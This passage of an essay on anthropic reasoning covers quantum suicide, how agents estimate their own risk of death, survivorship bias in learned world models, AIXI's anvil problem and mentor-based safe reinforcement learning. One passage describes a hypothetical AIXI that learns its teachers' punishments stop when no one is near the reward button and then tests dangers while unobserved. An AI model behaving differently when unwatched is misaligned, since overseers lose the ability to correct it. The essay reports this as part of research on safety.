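The dispute resembles an older one about why the constants of physics allow life. If there are many universes with different constants, some of them are likely to allow life. In 2000 the philosopher Roger White objected that the existence of many universes does not make it more likely that *this* one allows life. O'Brien thinks Papineau's argument has the same structure as White's objection, so anyone who accepts it must also give up using many universes to explain why the constants allow life. That would be awkward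 for Papineau and for two other prominent defenders of many worlds, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, who all seem to find such explanations viable.

O'Brien also thinks the argument needs a controversial view of personal identity. On one view, which O'Brien traces to Derek Parfit, a person who splits has several equally good successors, and nothing further settles which is really her. So after the experiment, "I" can refer only to the survivor. On David Lewis's view, there were two people all along who shared a past, and the survivor discovers which of them she was. O'Brien argues that "I am the survivor" counts as a discovery only on Lewis's view, and that Carroll and Wallace do not accept that view.

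Mallah's count avoids both problems. It only compares amounts of experience, so it does not depend on which successor is the experimenter. It also treats fine-tuning differently from the quantum gun, because if a single universe was unlikely to allow life, there would probably have been no observers at all, whereas billions of other people exist whether or not the experimenter survives the gun.

### Faulty equipment

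A survivor should also consider explanations unrelated to interpretations of quantum mechanics. PBS Space Time concedes that everyone else in the survivor's branch would probably assume that the equipment had broken, and they would be right to. Suppose that before the experiment, collapse and many worlds were about equally probable, there was one chance in a million that the device could not kill anyone, and one chance in a trillion that something would protect the physicist. The table gives the probabilities after an hour in the box.

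| Hypothesis | If the evidence is "this observer is alive" | If the evidence is "some branch contains a survivor" |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, device works | 1 in 2.3 trillion | 1 in 1.15 billion billion |
| Many worlds, device works | 1 in 2.3 trillion | 99.9998% |
| Device is faulty | 99.9999% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Something protects the physicist | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 billion |

Under the first description, a fault is almost certain. Under the second, many worlds and a fault predict survival equally well, but many worlds had a far higher prior probability, so the physicist has hardly any reason to inspect the equipment. If she goes back into the box, her chance of surviving depends on which column is right.

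Tegmark's experimenter tries to rule out a fault by occasionally moving her head away from the gun and checking that it fires. This excludes a gun that never fires, but not one that fails only when somebody is in front of it. A hidden safety sensor would have this effect, as would an assistant who secretly disconnects the trigger whenever she moves back.

### Protective mechanisms

A protective mechanism is anything that prevents fatal outcomes, whether a person, a machine or an unknown law of nature. Such a mechanism makes the probability of survival close to 1, so a long series of narrow escapes can make it a more likely explanation than luck, however improbable it was at first. It would also make further escapes likely, whereas a lucky survivor faces the same risk next time. Bystanders who see the escapes can draw the same conclusion, since the mechanism protects the person in the bystanders'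 branches too.

Confusing such a mechanism with a selection effect can lead people to misjudge danger. For example, some people have suggested that if a particle collider had an accident each time its operators tried to switch it on, enough accidents would show that it destroys the world whenever it works. They reason that survivors could remember only the failures.

Suppose each attempt to run the collider has a 10% chance of failing by accident, and six attempts in a row have failed. If the collider is harmless, the probability of six failures was one in a million. If it is deadly, the probability that people would be alive to remember six failures was also one in a million. The accidents are therefore no evidence that the collider is deadly. They seem to be evidence only if one takes survival as given, which raises the second probability to 1 and leaves the first unchanged.

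The accidents are strong evidence that something is causing them. If there was initially one chance in 10,000 that a saboteur or a careless contractor would break the machine every time, then after six failures the odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of that explanation over coincidence. The operators should expect a seventh failure, and they would reach the same conclusion if the machine were harmless.

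akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea of selection to the future. The essay assumes that we are more likely to find ourselves in histories that go on to contain many observers, and infers that if advanced AI is dangerous, we should take seriously the possibility of a disaster that delays it, such as a war over Taiwan. A commenter objects that this is the same as believing in a God-given psychic power that protects civilisation, under a more respectable name. The comparison is fair as far as the evidence goes. A proposed protection of this kind needs a prior probability, like any other mechanism, and the fact that we have survived so far does not distinguish it from simpler reasons for our safety.

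### A digit of π

Miller and Turchin describe a puzzle that shows how the expectation claim affects a person's other beliefs. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you do not know. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. You wake up if your guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. Otherwise you die in your sleep.

Your guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128. Of 1,000 people who try this, about 107 wake up, 100 who guessed correctly and about 7 who guessed wrong but got seven heads. If you wake up, you should be 93% sure of your guess. This is no problem for somebody who expects to die with a probability of 89%, because the much more likely case, in which the guess was wrong and the guesser died, balances the possible rise from 10% to 93%.

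If you are certain that you will wake up, no possible fall in your confidence balances the rise. You know tonight that you will be 93% sure tomorrow, so it seems you should be 93% sure already. That would let anyone predict an unknown digit of π by arranging to die if the guess is wrong.

Under the Born rule, you should be 10% sure of your guess before the night and 93% sure if you wake up. You might instead reason that you should stay 10% sure, because the digit is the same in every branch and, even if your guess is wrong, you will wake up in the branch where all the coins land heads. But if everyone who woke up believed this, they would be badly calibrated, since 93% of them would have guessed correctly. Miller and Turchin consider giving up on probabilities in such cases, accepting the power to predict digits, or supposing that future survival can affect which chance events happen now.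 They find the first two so unsatisfactory that they take the third seriously. None of these measures is needed if you use the Born rule.

### What the experimenter should expect

The philosopher Peter Lewis raised the expectation claim in 2000 as an objection to theories without collapse. Papineau summarises Peter Lewis's example in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003). You must either join the cat in its box for an hour, with a 50% chance of death, or refuse and risk a bad but non-fatal punishment. Peter Lewis argued that theories without collapse advise you to get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed, and that this advice is absurd.

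David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in a 2001 lecture published in 2004, after his death. He thought that if there is no collapse, one should expect experiences only in branches where one will have them, and so should never expect death. According to Papineau, Lewis regarded this as a reason to hope that there is a collapse, but acknowledged that it was not a reason to believe in one.

Papineau replies that Peter Lewis has assumed, without defending it, a decision rule that counts only what happens to your successors. Another rule counts every outcome by its weight, including those where you have no successor. Suppose that coming out unharmed is worth 100, refusing is worth 80 and death is worth 0. Getting in is then worth 100 under the first rule, so you should do it, but only 50 under the second, so you should refuse, as you would if there were a single world.

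Papineau disputes one argument for the first rule, that only experiences matter and death is not an experience. He says he could reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after he dies, even if nobody ever sees it. An outcome that lacks his future experiences is also worse than one that has them. And if outcomes without experience did not count, people who believe in a single world should ignore death too.

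Another reason is that the survivor will be certain of having survived. Peter Lewis writes that probabilities of outcomes with successors need to be "renormalized until they sum to one". Papineau thinks this applies the survivor's certainty too early. Similarly, a lottery winner is certain of having won, but her ticket was not a safe investment when she bought it.

O'Brien objects that under many worlds there was never an objective 50% chance of survival, because both outcomes were certain to happen. There are only weights, and the dispute is over whether they should guide a person's expectations about death. O'Brien distinguishes asking what will happen from asking which futures you will find yourself in. The second question is conditional, like asking what kind of home you could give a child if you had one. Futures without you are irrelevant to it, just as futures without a child are irrelevant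 to the question about the home.

This makes the expectation claim consistent with the Born rule but much less interesting. "If I have a successor, that successor will be alive" is also true of someone facing an ordinary firing squad, and it gives no reason to choose that risk. Similarly, a parent choosing a home for a possible child still has to decide separately whether to have the child.

### Whether the risk is harmless

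The harmlessness claim follows from the expectation claim only if one also decides that futures without oneself do not matter. O'Brien treats this as a question of values that physics cannot settle, and Wallace admits that he has no decisive argument against the view. But someone who held it should be willing to enter the box with the nucleus for a one-dollar prize, as long as death would be instant and nobody else would suffer from it.

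Mallah doubts that many people have these values. In his discussions with believers in quantum suicide, he found that they did want more conscious life but did not expect to lose any. He argues that they would lose half of it with each shot. If the gun wounded its victims and they took several minutes to die, there would be both unharmed and dying copies during those minutes, and taking part would plainly have been a bad idea. The unharmed copies would be no better off once the dying ones were gone. If death had been instant, the survivors would be in exactly the same physical state, so a quicker death can't make the experiment harmless.

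The philosopher Paul Tappenden had argued against Papineau that expectations might stop following branch weights when death is possible. Mallah replies that this would make sense only if the amount of consciousness in the surviving branches grew to replace what the other branches lost. It has no way to grow, because events in one branch don't physically affect the others. Mallah wrote his paper partly because he feared people would act on the argument.

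If death follows the branching after any delay, as it does in the slow deaths, several copies exist in the meantime who do not yet know their fate. Each should give itself the ordinary chance of survival. O'Brien therefore considers only cases without a delay, chiefly vacuum decay.

O'Brien uses a story to support expecting survival. In it, people have run a new kind of fusion reactor for twenty years when physicists discover that it should trigger vacuum decay within about five minutes. Nobody can easily switch the reactors off. People are terrified at first, but they get used to being alive, and most come to expect that they always will be. O'Brien suggests that this attitude is easier to live with and may better reflect what people value.

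The people in the story could better explain their survival by concluding that the theory is wrong and the reactors are safe. If five minutes is the average wait, the chance of lasting twenty years is e^(−2,100,000), a number with more than 900,000 zeros after the decimal point. No physical theory deserves enough confidence to remain credible after an outcome it makes that improbable. O'Brien stipulates that scientists have considered and rejected an error in the theory, but in any realistic version they would be right to accept that explanation. O'Brien also concedes that almost all successors of the original population are dead, so the story describes only how the remaining few would feel.

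### From quantum suicide to quantum immortality

Quantum immortality extends the claim that a person should expect to survive to every cause of death. Any illness or accident leaves some branch, however small its weight, in which the person lives on. Most ways of barely surviving leave a person injured or ill, so someone who could expect only to survive should expect to grow steadily weaker without ever dying, a consequence David Lewis called terrifying.

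Tegmark did not accept this extension even when he defended the quantum gun. In a comment that Mallah quotes, he wrote that a sound argument for immortality would lead him to expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet", and that this would discredit many worlds. He argued that in most deaths awareness fades gradually, without the sudden change that the gun produces. Mallah replied that a fading copy in one branch does not reduce the consciousness in others, where the person is still fully awake. Those branches lose weight over time whether death is sudden or slow. Tegmark later changed his mind about the gun, and now thinks that an experimenter should expect only the normal chance of survival.

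Mallah argues that if everyone's conscious life continued forever without losing measure, almost all moments of experience would belong to extremely old people. Suppose one theory gives people 100 years of experience and another gives them 10,000. The probability that a random moment falls in the first century is 1 under the first theory and 1/100 under the second. Someone who started with even odds and finds herself at an ordinary age should give the longer life a probability of about 1%. If the longer life is endless, the probability falls to zero.

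This is the same kind of reasoning as the doomsday argument, and someone who rejects SSA for moments of experience can reject it. A believer in quantum immortality could also say that the very old branches have little weight. Mallah would agree, since his theory allows an endless series of branches with ever smaller weight. But then the chance of finding oneself in one of them is small, which is what mortality looks like under many worlds.

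### Comparison with the ordinary survivor

A believer in quantum immortality, who expects only to survive, differs from an agent whose estimated death risk has fallen almost to zero. AIXI's estimate also tends to zero as it survives. Such an agent starts with an estimate above zero and lowers it because survival was more probable in safer worlds. It also accepts that most agents like itself in dangerous worlds have died. The believer starts at zero, and no observation could change that estimate. This position also differs from the no-evidence view, under which an agent that starts with an estimate of 5% keeps it at 5%.

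The difference is clearest when the risk is known. Suppose three people each face a quantum gun. The first is certain that it works, the second thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it can never fire, and the third expects only to survive.

| Clicks so far | Risk at the next shot, if certain the gun works | Risk if it may be faulty | Risk if one expects only to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
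| 0 | 50% | 49.95% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 24.7% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.05% | 0 |

A person who is certain that the gun works learns nothing from surviving, because they have no safer hypothesis to move towards. If they allow for a fault, they lower their estimate of the danger with each click, and can check that estimate against a larger group. If a million people faced such guns and a thousand of the guns were faulty, about 1,976 people would be alive after ten shots, 976 of them facing a working gun. The next shot would kill about 488, or 24.7% of those still alive. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the same figures describe branch weights instead of numbers of people.

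## Evidence other than one's own survival

Someone can test a quantum gun on a sandbag, but the test is informative only if the gun would also fire at a person. An agent can also learn about its risk of death from injuries it survives, the deaths of others, a model of its own body, and advice. In each case, the agent needs a similar assumption to connect the evidence to its own death.

### Injuries that might have killed

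When Jack estimated how often supervolcanoes erupt, he already knew the chance of surviving an eruption. Suppose an agent has to learn both how often a dangerous event, such as a fall, happens and the chance of surviving it. At each step the event happens with probability p, and the agent survives it with probability q. Each step therefore has probability 1 − p of no event, pq of an event the agent survives, and p(1 − q) of death.

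A living agent's record contains only the first two outcomes. If there were events in k of n steps, the likelihood of the record is

(1 − p)^(n − k) × (pq)^k = [p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)] × q^k

As in Jack's case, the part in square brackets depends only on p and the last factor depends only on q, so an agent whose prior beliefs about p and q are independent can update them separately. Its estimate of p may rise or fall, as it would for a coin. But q^k increases with q, so every event the agent survives raises its estimate of q, and nothing in the record can lower it. The values that fit best are always p = k/n and q = 1, which would mean that these events never kill.

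With uniform priors, the estimate of p is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the estimated chance that the next event kills is 1/(k + 2). Multiplying them gives the estimated death risk. The table compares the results after 100 steps with those of an agent that already knows q is 0.1.

| Events survived in 100 steps | Estimated event rate | Estimated chance that an event kills | Estimated death risk per step | Death risk if the agent knows q = 0.1 |
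|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 33% | 0.65% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 20% | 0.78% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 8.3% | 0.90% | 9.7% |

If an agent knows how lethal the events are, its estimated risk of death rises sharply as they accumulate. The estimate hardly rises if the agent has to learn the lethality from its own record, because each event it survives makes events seem more common but also less dangerous. After 100 steps, its estimate is below 1/102, or about 0.98%, however many events it has survived. Surviving another event can even lower the estimate. If the agent has survived nine events in 100 steps and survives a tenth at the next step, its estimate drops from 0.891% to 0.890%.

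The agent can do better if it observes how severe each event was and knows what severity would kill it. Suppose falls of more than ten metres are always fatal and shorter ones never are. Fall heights follow an exponential distribution, but the agent doesn't know whether the average is two metres, which would make 99.3% of falls survivable, or ten, which would make only 63.2% survivable. Surviving a one-metre fall favours the two-metre average by about 3.4 to 1. Surviving a nine-metre fall favours the ten-metre average by about 7.3 to 1, because such falls are rare if the average is two metres. The agent can therefore learn from a near miss that falls are deadlier than it thought. But it must already know the ten-metre limit, which it could not have learned by exceeding it because the fall would have killed it.

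### The deaths of others

Like Eddington's life-insurance company, an agent can use records of other people's deaths, if it thinks that it shares its peers' risk.

Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has survived 200 steps. From its own record alone, it estimates its death risk at 1/202, or about 0.5% per step. It then learns that 50 deaths have occurred in 1,000 steps lived by its peers. If everyone has the same risk, it can pool the records, which gives 50 deaths in 1,200 steps and an estimate of

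(1 + 50) / (2 + 1,200) = 4.2%

The agent's estimate has risen more than eightfold without any danger to the agent. Its own survival is now a small part of a larger sample, but it still affects the estimate, which would have been 5.1% from the peers' record alone.

The weak point is the assumption that the risk is shared. Suppose the agent takes its peers' risk to be 5% per step, but gives a 1% prior probability to being exempt, with no risk at all. The deaths of its peers are no evidence against this, because they were equally likely whether or not the agent is exempt. Its own survival is evidence for it. The probability of surviving 200 steps is 1 for an exempt agent and 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%, for an ordinary one. The odds on exemption are therefore

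(0.01 × 1) / (0.99 × 0.000035) ≈ 290

to 1. They were already even after about 90 steps. The agent now estimates its risk at the next step at less than 0.02%, far lower than the 0.5% it reached without knowing anything about its peers.

This reasoning is correct if one agent in a hundred is exempt, as might happen in an epidemic where a few people are immune. Among 100,000 agents, the survivors after 200 steps would be all 1,000 exempt agents and three or four of the others. If nobody is exempt, every survivor who started with the 1% prior is wrong to think it probably is, and its own death cannot correct the error because it will not be alive to update.

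Peers can provide evidence about how common exemption is. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior on the share of agents who are exempt, then learns that its N peers have all died. Before it counts its own survival, the odds against its being exempt are N + 1 to 1. An ordinary agent has about one chance in 28,500 of surviving 200 steps, so an agent that has survived that long must know of about 28,500 peer deaths to keep its probability of being exempt from exceeding one half. The number of deaths needed doubles with every 13 or 14 further steps the agent survives. A record large enough to convince a young agent that it is mortal may therefore be too small to convince an old one.

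### Records that leave out the failures

Other agents' records help only if they include the cases that ended badly. Engineers who build self-driving cars have recently run into this problem with world models, programs that take a camera image and a planned path and generate a video of what would happen next. They train these programs mainly on recordings of ordinary driving, in which even the dangerous moments usually end safely.

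*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that had ended in a collision. Each model received a single image from about half a second before impact and the path the car then took. People watched the generated videos and counted the collisions. Vista produced a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In the other videos, the car left the path given to the model, the other vehicle matched the car's speed, or a van vanished.

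A new model was trained on a roughly equal mixture of ordinary driving and dashcam footage that included thousands of crashes. It produced a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also produced collisions in 8% of uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for each of the older models. These differences cannot be attributed to the crash footage alone, because the new model also had a different training objective and had already been trained on other footage from the same collection.

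The researchers then tested whether better predictions improved decisions. They drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and used the models to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's videos led to braking in only 30% of cases, while the new model led to braking every time. Before the dummy started to cross, when continuing was correct, Vista led to the right choice every time and the new model 90% of the time.

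Models that simulate robots show a similar but less consistent pattern. In one *MiraBench* (2026) case, the instructions described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of it succeeding. However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations could still generate realistic failures, such as missed grasps. Before fine-tuning, the model may have learned enough about objects to predict the result of a bad movement.

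Making a model more pessimistic also doesn't necessarily make it accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a test in which researchers labelled all of a robot's altered movements as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model was less optimistic but much worse at distinguishing good actions from bad than a model trained on the true outcomes. The same would be true of an agent that added a fixed amount to every death risk.

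A cleaner experiment, in *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), shows what a learner loses by taking survival as given. Simulated robots learn to reach a goal from the states they have visited, and an episode ends if the robot falls or enters a hazard. The standard method uses only the states before the failure and rescales their weights to sum to 1, much as the normalised environment removes the chance of death. In these experiments, each state counts for 1% less than the one before. A run that ends after ten steps should therefore have only about 9.6% of the weight of an endless one, but rescaling gives both the same weight.

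Li and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the missing factor, the chance that a randomly chosen future moment comes before failure, and included the estimate when the robot chose its actions. This change alone raised a simulated humanoid's average survival from 114 steps to 397, out of a maximum of 1,000, and its time at the goal from 14 steps to 289. The correction is possible because these robots restart after each failure, so the learner can count its failures. A mortal agent would have to get the same factor from its prior or from others.

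### Whether AIXI can count itself among the mortal

Pooling also assumes that an agent can recognise that it is the same kind of thing as its peers. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI cannot. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them contains a complete copy of it. AIXI can learn about its robot body, and it can predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips. But its definition assumes that its future actions will always come from its own calculation, using an intact memory. Its hypotheses do not include the possibility that breaking the chips would corrupt or end that calculation.

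This difficulty is called the anvil problem because Bensinger fears that an agent like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. A person who sees someone crushed by an anvil can conclude that anvils are dangerous to people, including themselves. An AIXI that sees another AIXI crushed only receives another percept. Its own percepts continue, and it has no hypothesis in which it and the other machine are the same kind of thing.

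AIXI does consider programs that stop producing percepts, as Cole Wyeth points out in a comment on the essay. Bensinger accepts that such programs could be included, but thinks they represent the end of everything instead of a world that continues without AIXI. They also start with a lower prior probability, because a program that reproduces AIXI's past and then halts when the anvil lands is longer than one that reproduces the same past and carries on. Someone who sees the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well expect it to reach zero and stay there, but observations from an ordinary life before an accident contain no such countdown.

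Three AIXI researchers commented on a draft. One saw no real difference between receiving no further percepts and seeing blackness forever with the lowest reward, which AIXI can predict like anything else. This researcher also thought that any agent, including a human, might drop an anvil on itself if it had never learned what anvils do. Another thought that AIXI could observe enough of its body to model it adequately, and suspected that the right experience could bring the probability AIXI assigns to dying arbitrarily close to 1, but said that the question deserved a formal proof or disproof. Wyeth reports that Hutter takes a similar view and expects the agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, as people see their own hands when they write.

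AIXI might learn to avoid danger from a teacher who lowers its reward whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI what its teachers punish, which may differ from what would kill it. AIXI might notice that punishments stop when nobody is near the reward button, and then test whether the edge of a cliff is safe when it is alone. A commenter observes that without supervision, similar mistakes would have maimed or killed his own children. Bensinger agrees that people need data too, but asks whether AIXI ever outgrows its need for a supervisor.

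Two other comments suggest data that might help. In one, several machines running a computable version of AIXI can read one another's percepts. If an anvil crushes one of them, the others receive garbage from it and might infer that their own percepts would also turn to garbage if they were crushed. In the other, a single agent runs on several machines, each in a different city, that share their data. Each time it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that city, so it could work out what losing all of them would mean. Losing one machine injures this agent without killing it, so the agent still has to assume that the last machine is like the others.

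### Learning from harmless tampering

Wyeth has since proposed a way for AIXI to use tampering that does no lasting damage as evidence of the danger. The idea came from a disagreement with Hutter, which turned out to be about what AIXI does when its history contains an action it would not have chosen.

Under the usual definition, AIXI accepts the recorded action and continues from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. You learn nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes. Similarly, if engineers interfere with AIXI's chips and it acts strangely, AIXI treats the strange action as one that somebody chose and learns nothing about its chips.

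Wyeth's version ignores its recorded actions and uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have done at each step. Suppose engineers pass a current through one of its chips. The agent calculates that it should raise its left arm, but its camera shows its right arm going up. An ordinary AIXI has "raise right arm" in its history, so it has nothing to explain. Wyeth's agent is sure that it chose the left arm, so it needs a hypothesis under which that choice moves the right arm whenever current flows through the chip. Physical laws that describe the chip would provide one, and they also imply that crushing the chip would permanently stop the agent's choices from controlling its arms.

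Once the agent has found laws that explain the tampering, a hypothesis in which a falling anvil does no harm has to add an exception to them. The exception makes its program longer, so a simplicity prior gives it less weight. In the lamp puzzle, by contrast, the safe world had the shorter program.

Wyeth proves that, as long as the tampering follows a computable rule, the agent's percepts have the same probabilities as those of an ordinary AIXI in a world whose rules include the tampering. The agent therefore copes with tampering as well as AIXI copes with any other feature of its surroundings. It learns only that it could permanently lose the power to act on its choices, and never comes to believe that the choices themselves depend on its chips. That may be enough for choosing actions, since a powerless agent has no more effect on the world than a dead one.

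The proposal requires that engineers safely tamper with the agent before it can reach an anvil, and that the agent can see its own actions. The proof also assumes that the agent recalculates its choices exactly, which no real program could do. Wyeth notes that an approximation given more computing power might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines a more direct change, in which the agent tries to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. This "joint AIXI" can fail even when each percept just repeats the agent's last action. For some endless sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts tends to zero, whereas AIXI's stays above a fixed positive level. This sequence is a worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it.

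Rescaling the predictions to sum to 1 allows joint AIXI to learn any computable, deterministic environment that never stops. But it also removes the amount by which the predictions fell short of 1, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's estimate of its death risk. On that interpretation, rescaling removes the agent's only way of representing its own death.

The paper also reviews more ambitious designs. Reflective AIXI has access to an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, so the agent can be one of its own hypotheses. An algorithm with unlimited time could approximate Reflective AIXI's behaviour ever more closely, but the design still models an agent with unbounded computing power, and it is unclear how that agent would treat improvements to itself. Another design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its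 own behaviour as well as its environment. In the most extreme design, the agent is just part of the data inside the program that runs the universe. According to the paper, this probably makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. None of the paper's theorems cover whether such agents can learn their own risk of death.

### Advice from someone who knows the traps

An agent that cannot work out which actions are fatal could ask someone else. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with an agent that has two actions, a and b. In one possible world, a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but using b even once leads to zero reward forever, whatever the agent does next. In the other, a and b are swapped. No learning method can do well in both worlds, because the agent can only tell them apart by trying an action that may be fatal.

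Kosoy adds a third option, which is to let an adviser choose the action while the agent watches. In this example, one such choice is enough to identify the trap. If the adviser takes a, the agent learns that b is fatal even though nobody has tried it.

The method assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every situation it has more than some minimum probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how the adviser behaves in it. It picks one at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the adviser would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the agent lets the adviser choose instead.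 The agent updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so that a very unlikely danger doesn't make it defer to the adviser forever.

Unlike survival, advice can raise a living agent's estimate of a constant danger. Suppose that jumping off a ledge is either fatal or the best thing to do, and that ε is 0.1. If jumping were best, the adviser would decline less than 90% of the time. If the adviser has 20 chances to jump and never does, the odds that jumping is fatal rise by a factor of at least 1/0.9^20, or about 8.2, which is the same factor by which twenty green lights lowered the odds on the deadly world.

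Kosoy proves upper limits on how much reward the agent loses and how often it has to ask. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its average loss per step falls to a tenth, while the limit on the number of times it asks rises tenfold. It therefore asks on a smaller share of its steps as it plans further ahead. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

The agent cannot test the assumption that the adviser is safe, because every hypothesis it considers includes that assumption. The method also treats an action as safe if there is any chance the adviser would take it. If the agent knew that the adviser had a one-in-a-billion chance of stepping into a trap by mistake, it would no longer see a reason to ask before taking the same step, and might take it routinely.

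Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) show in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* that, in their setting, any method that avoids irreparable errors by asking a mentor also earns high rewards. Their agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so it does not have to ask about each separately.

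*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain from acting. The agent can avoid irreparable errors and still learn by abstaining whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, provided that the situations it meets keep coming from the same distribution. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial.
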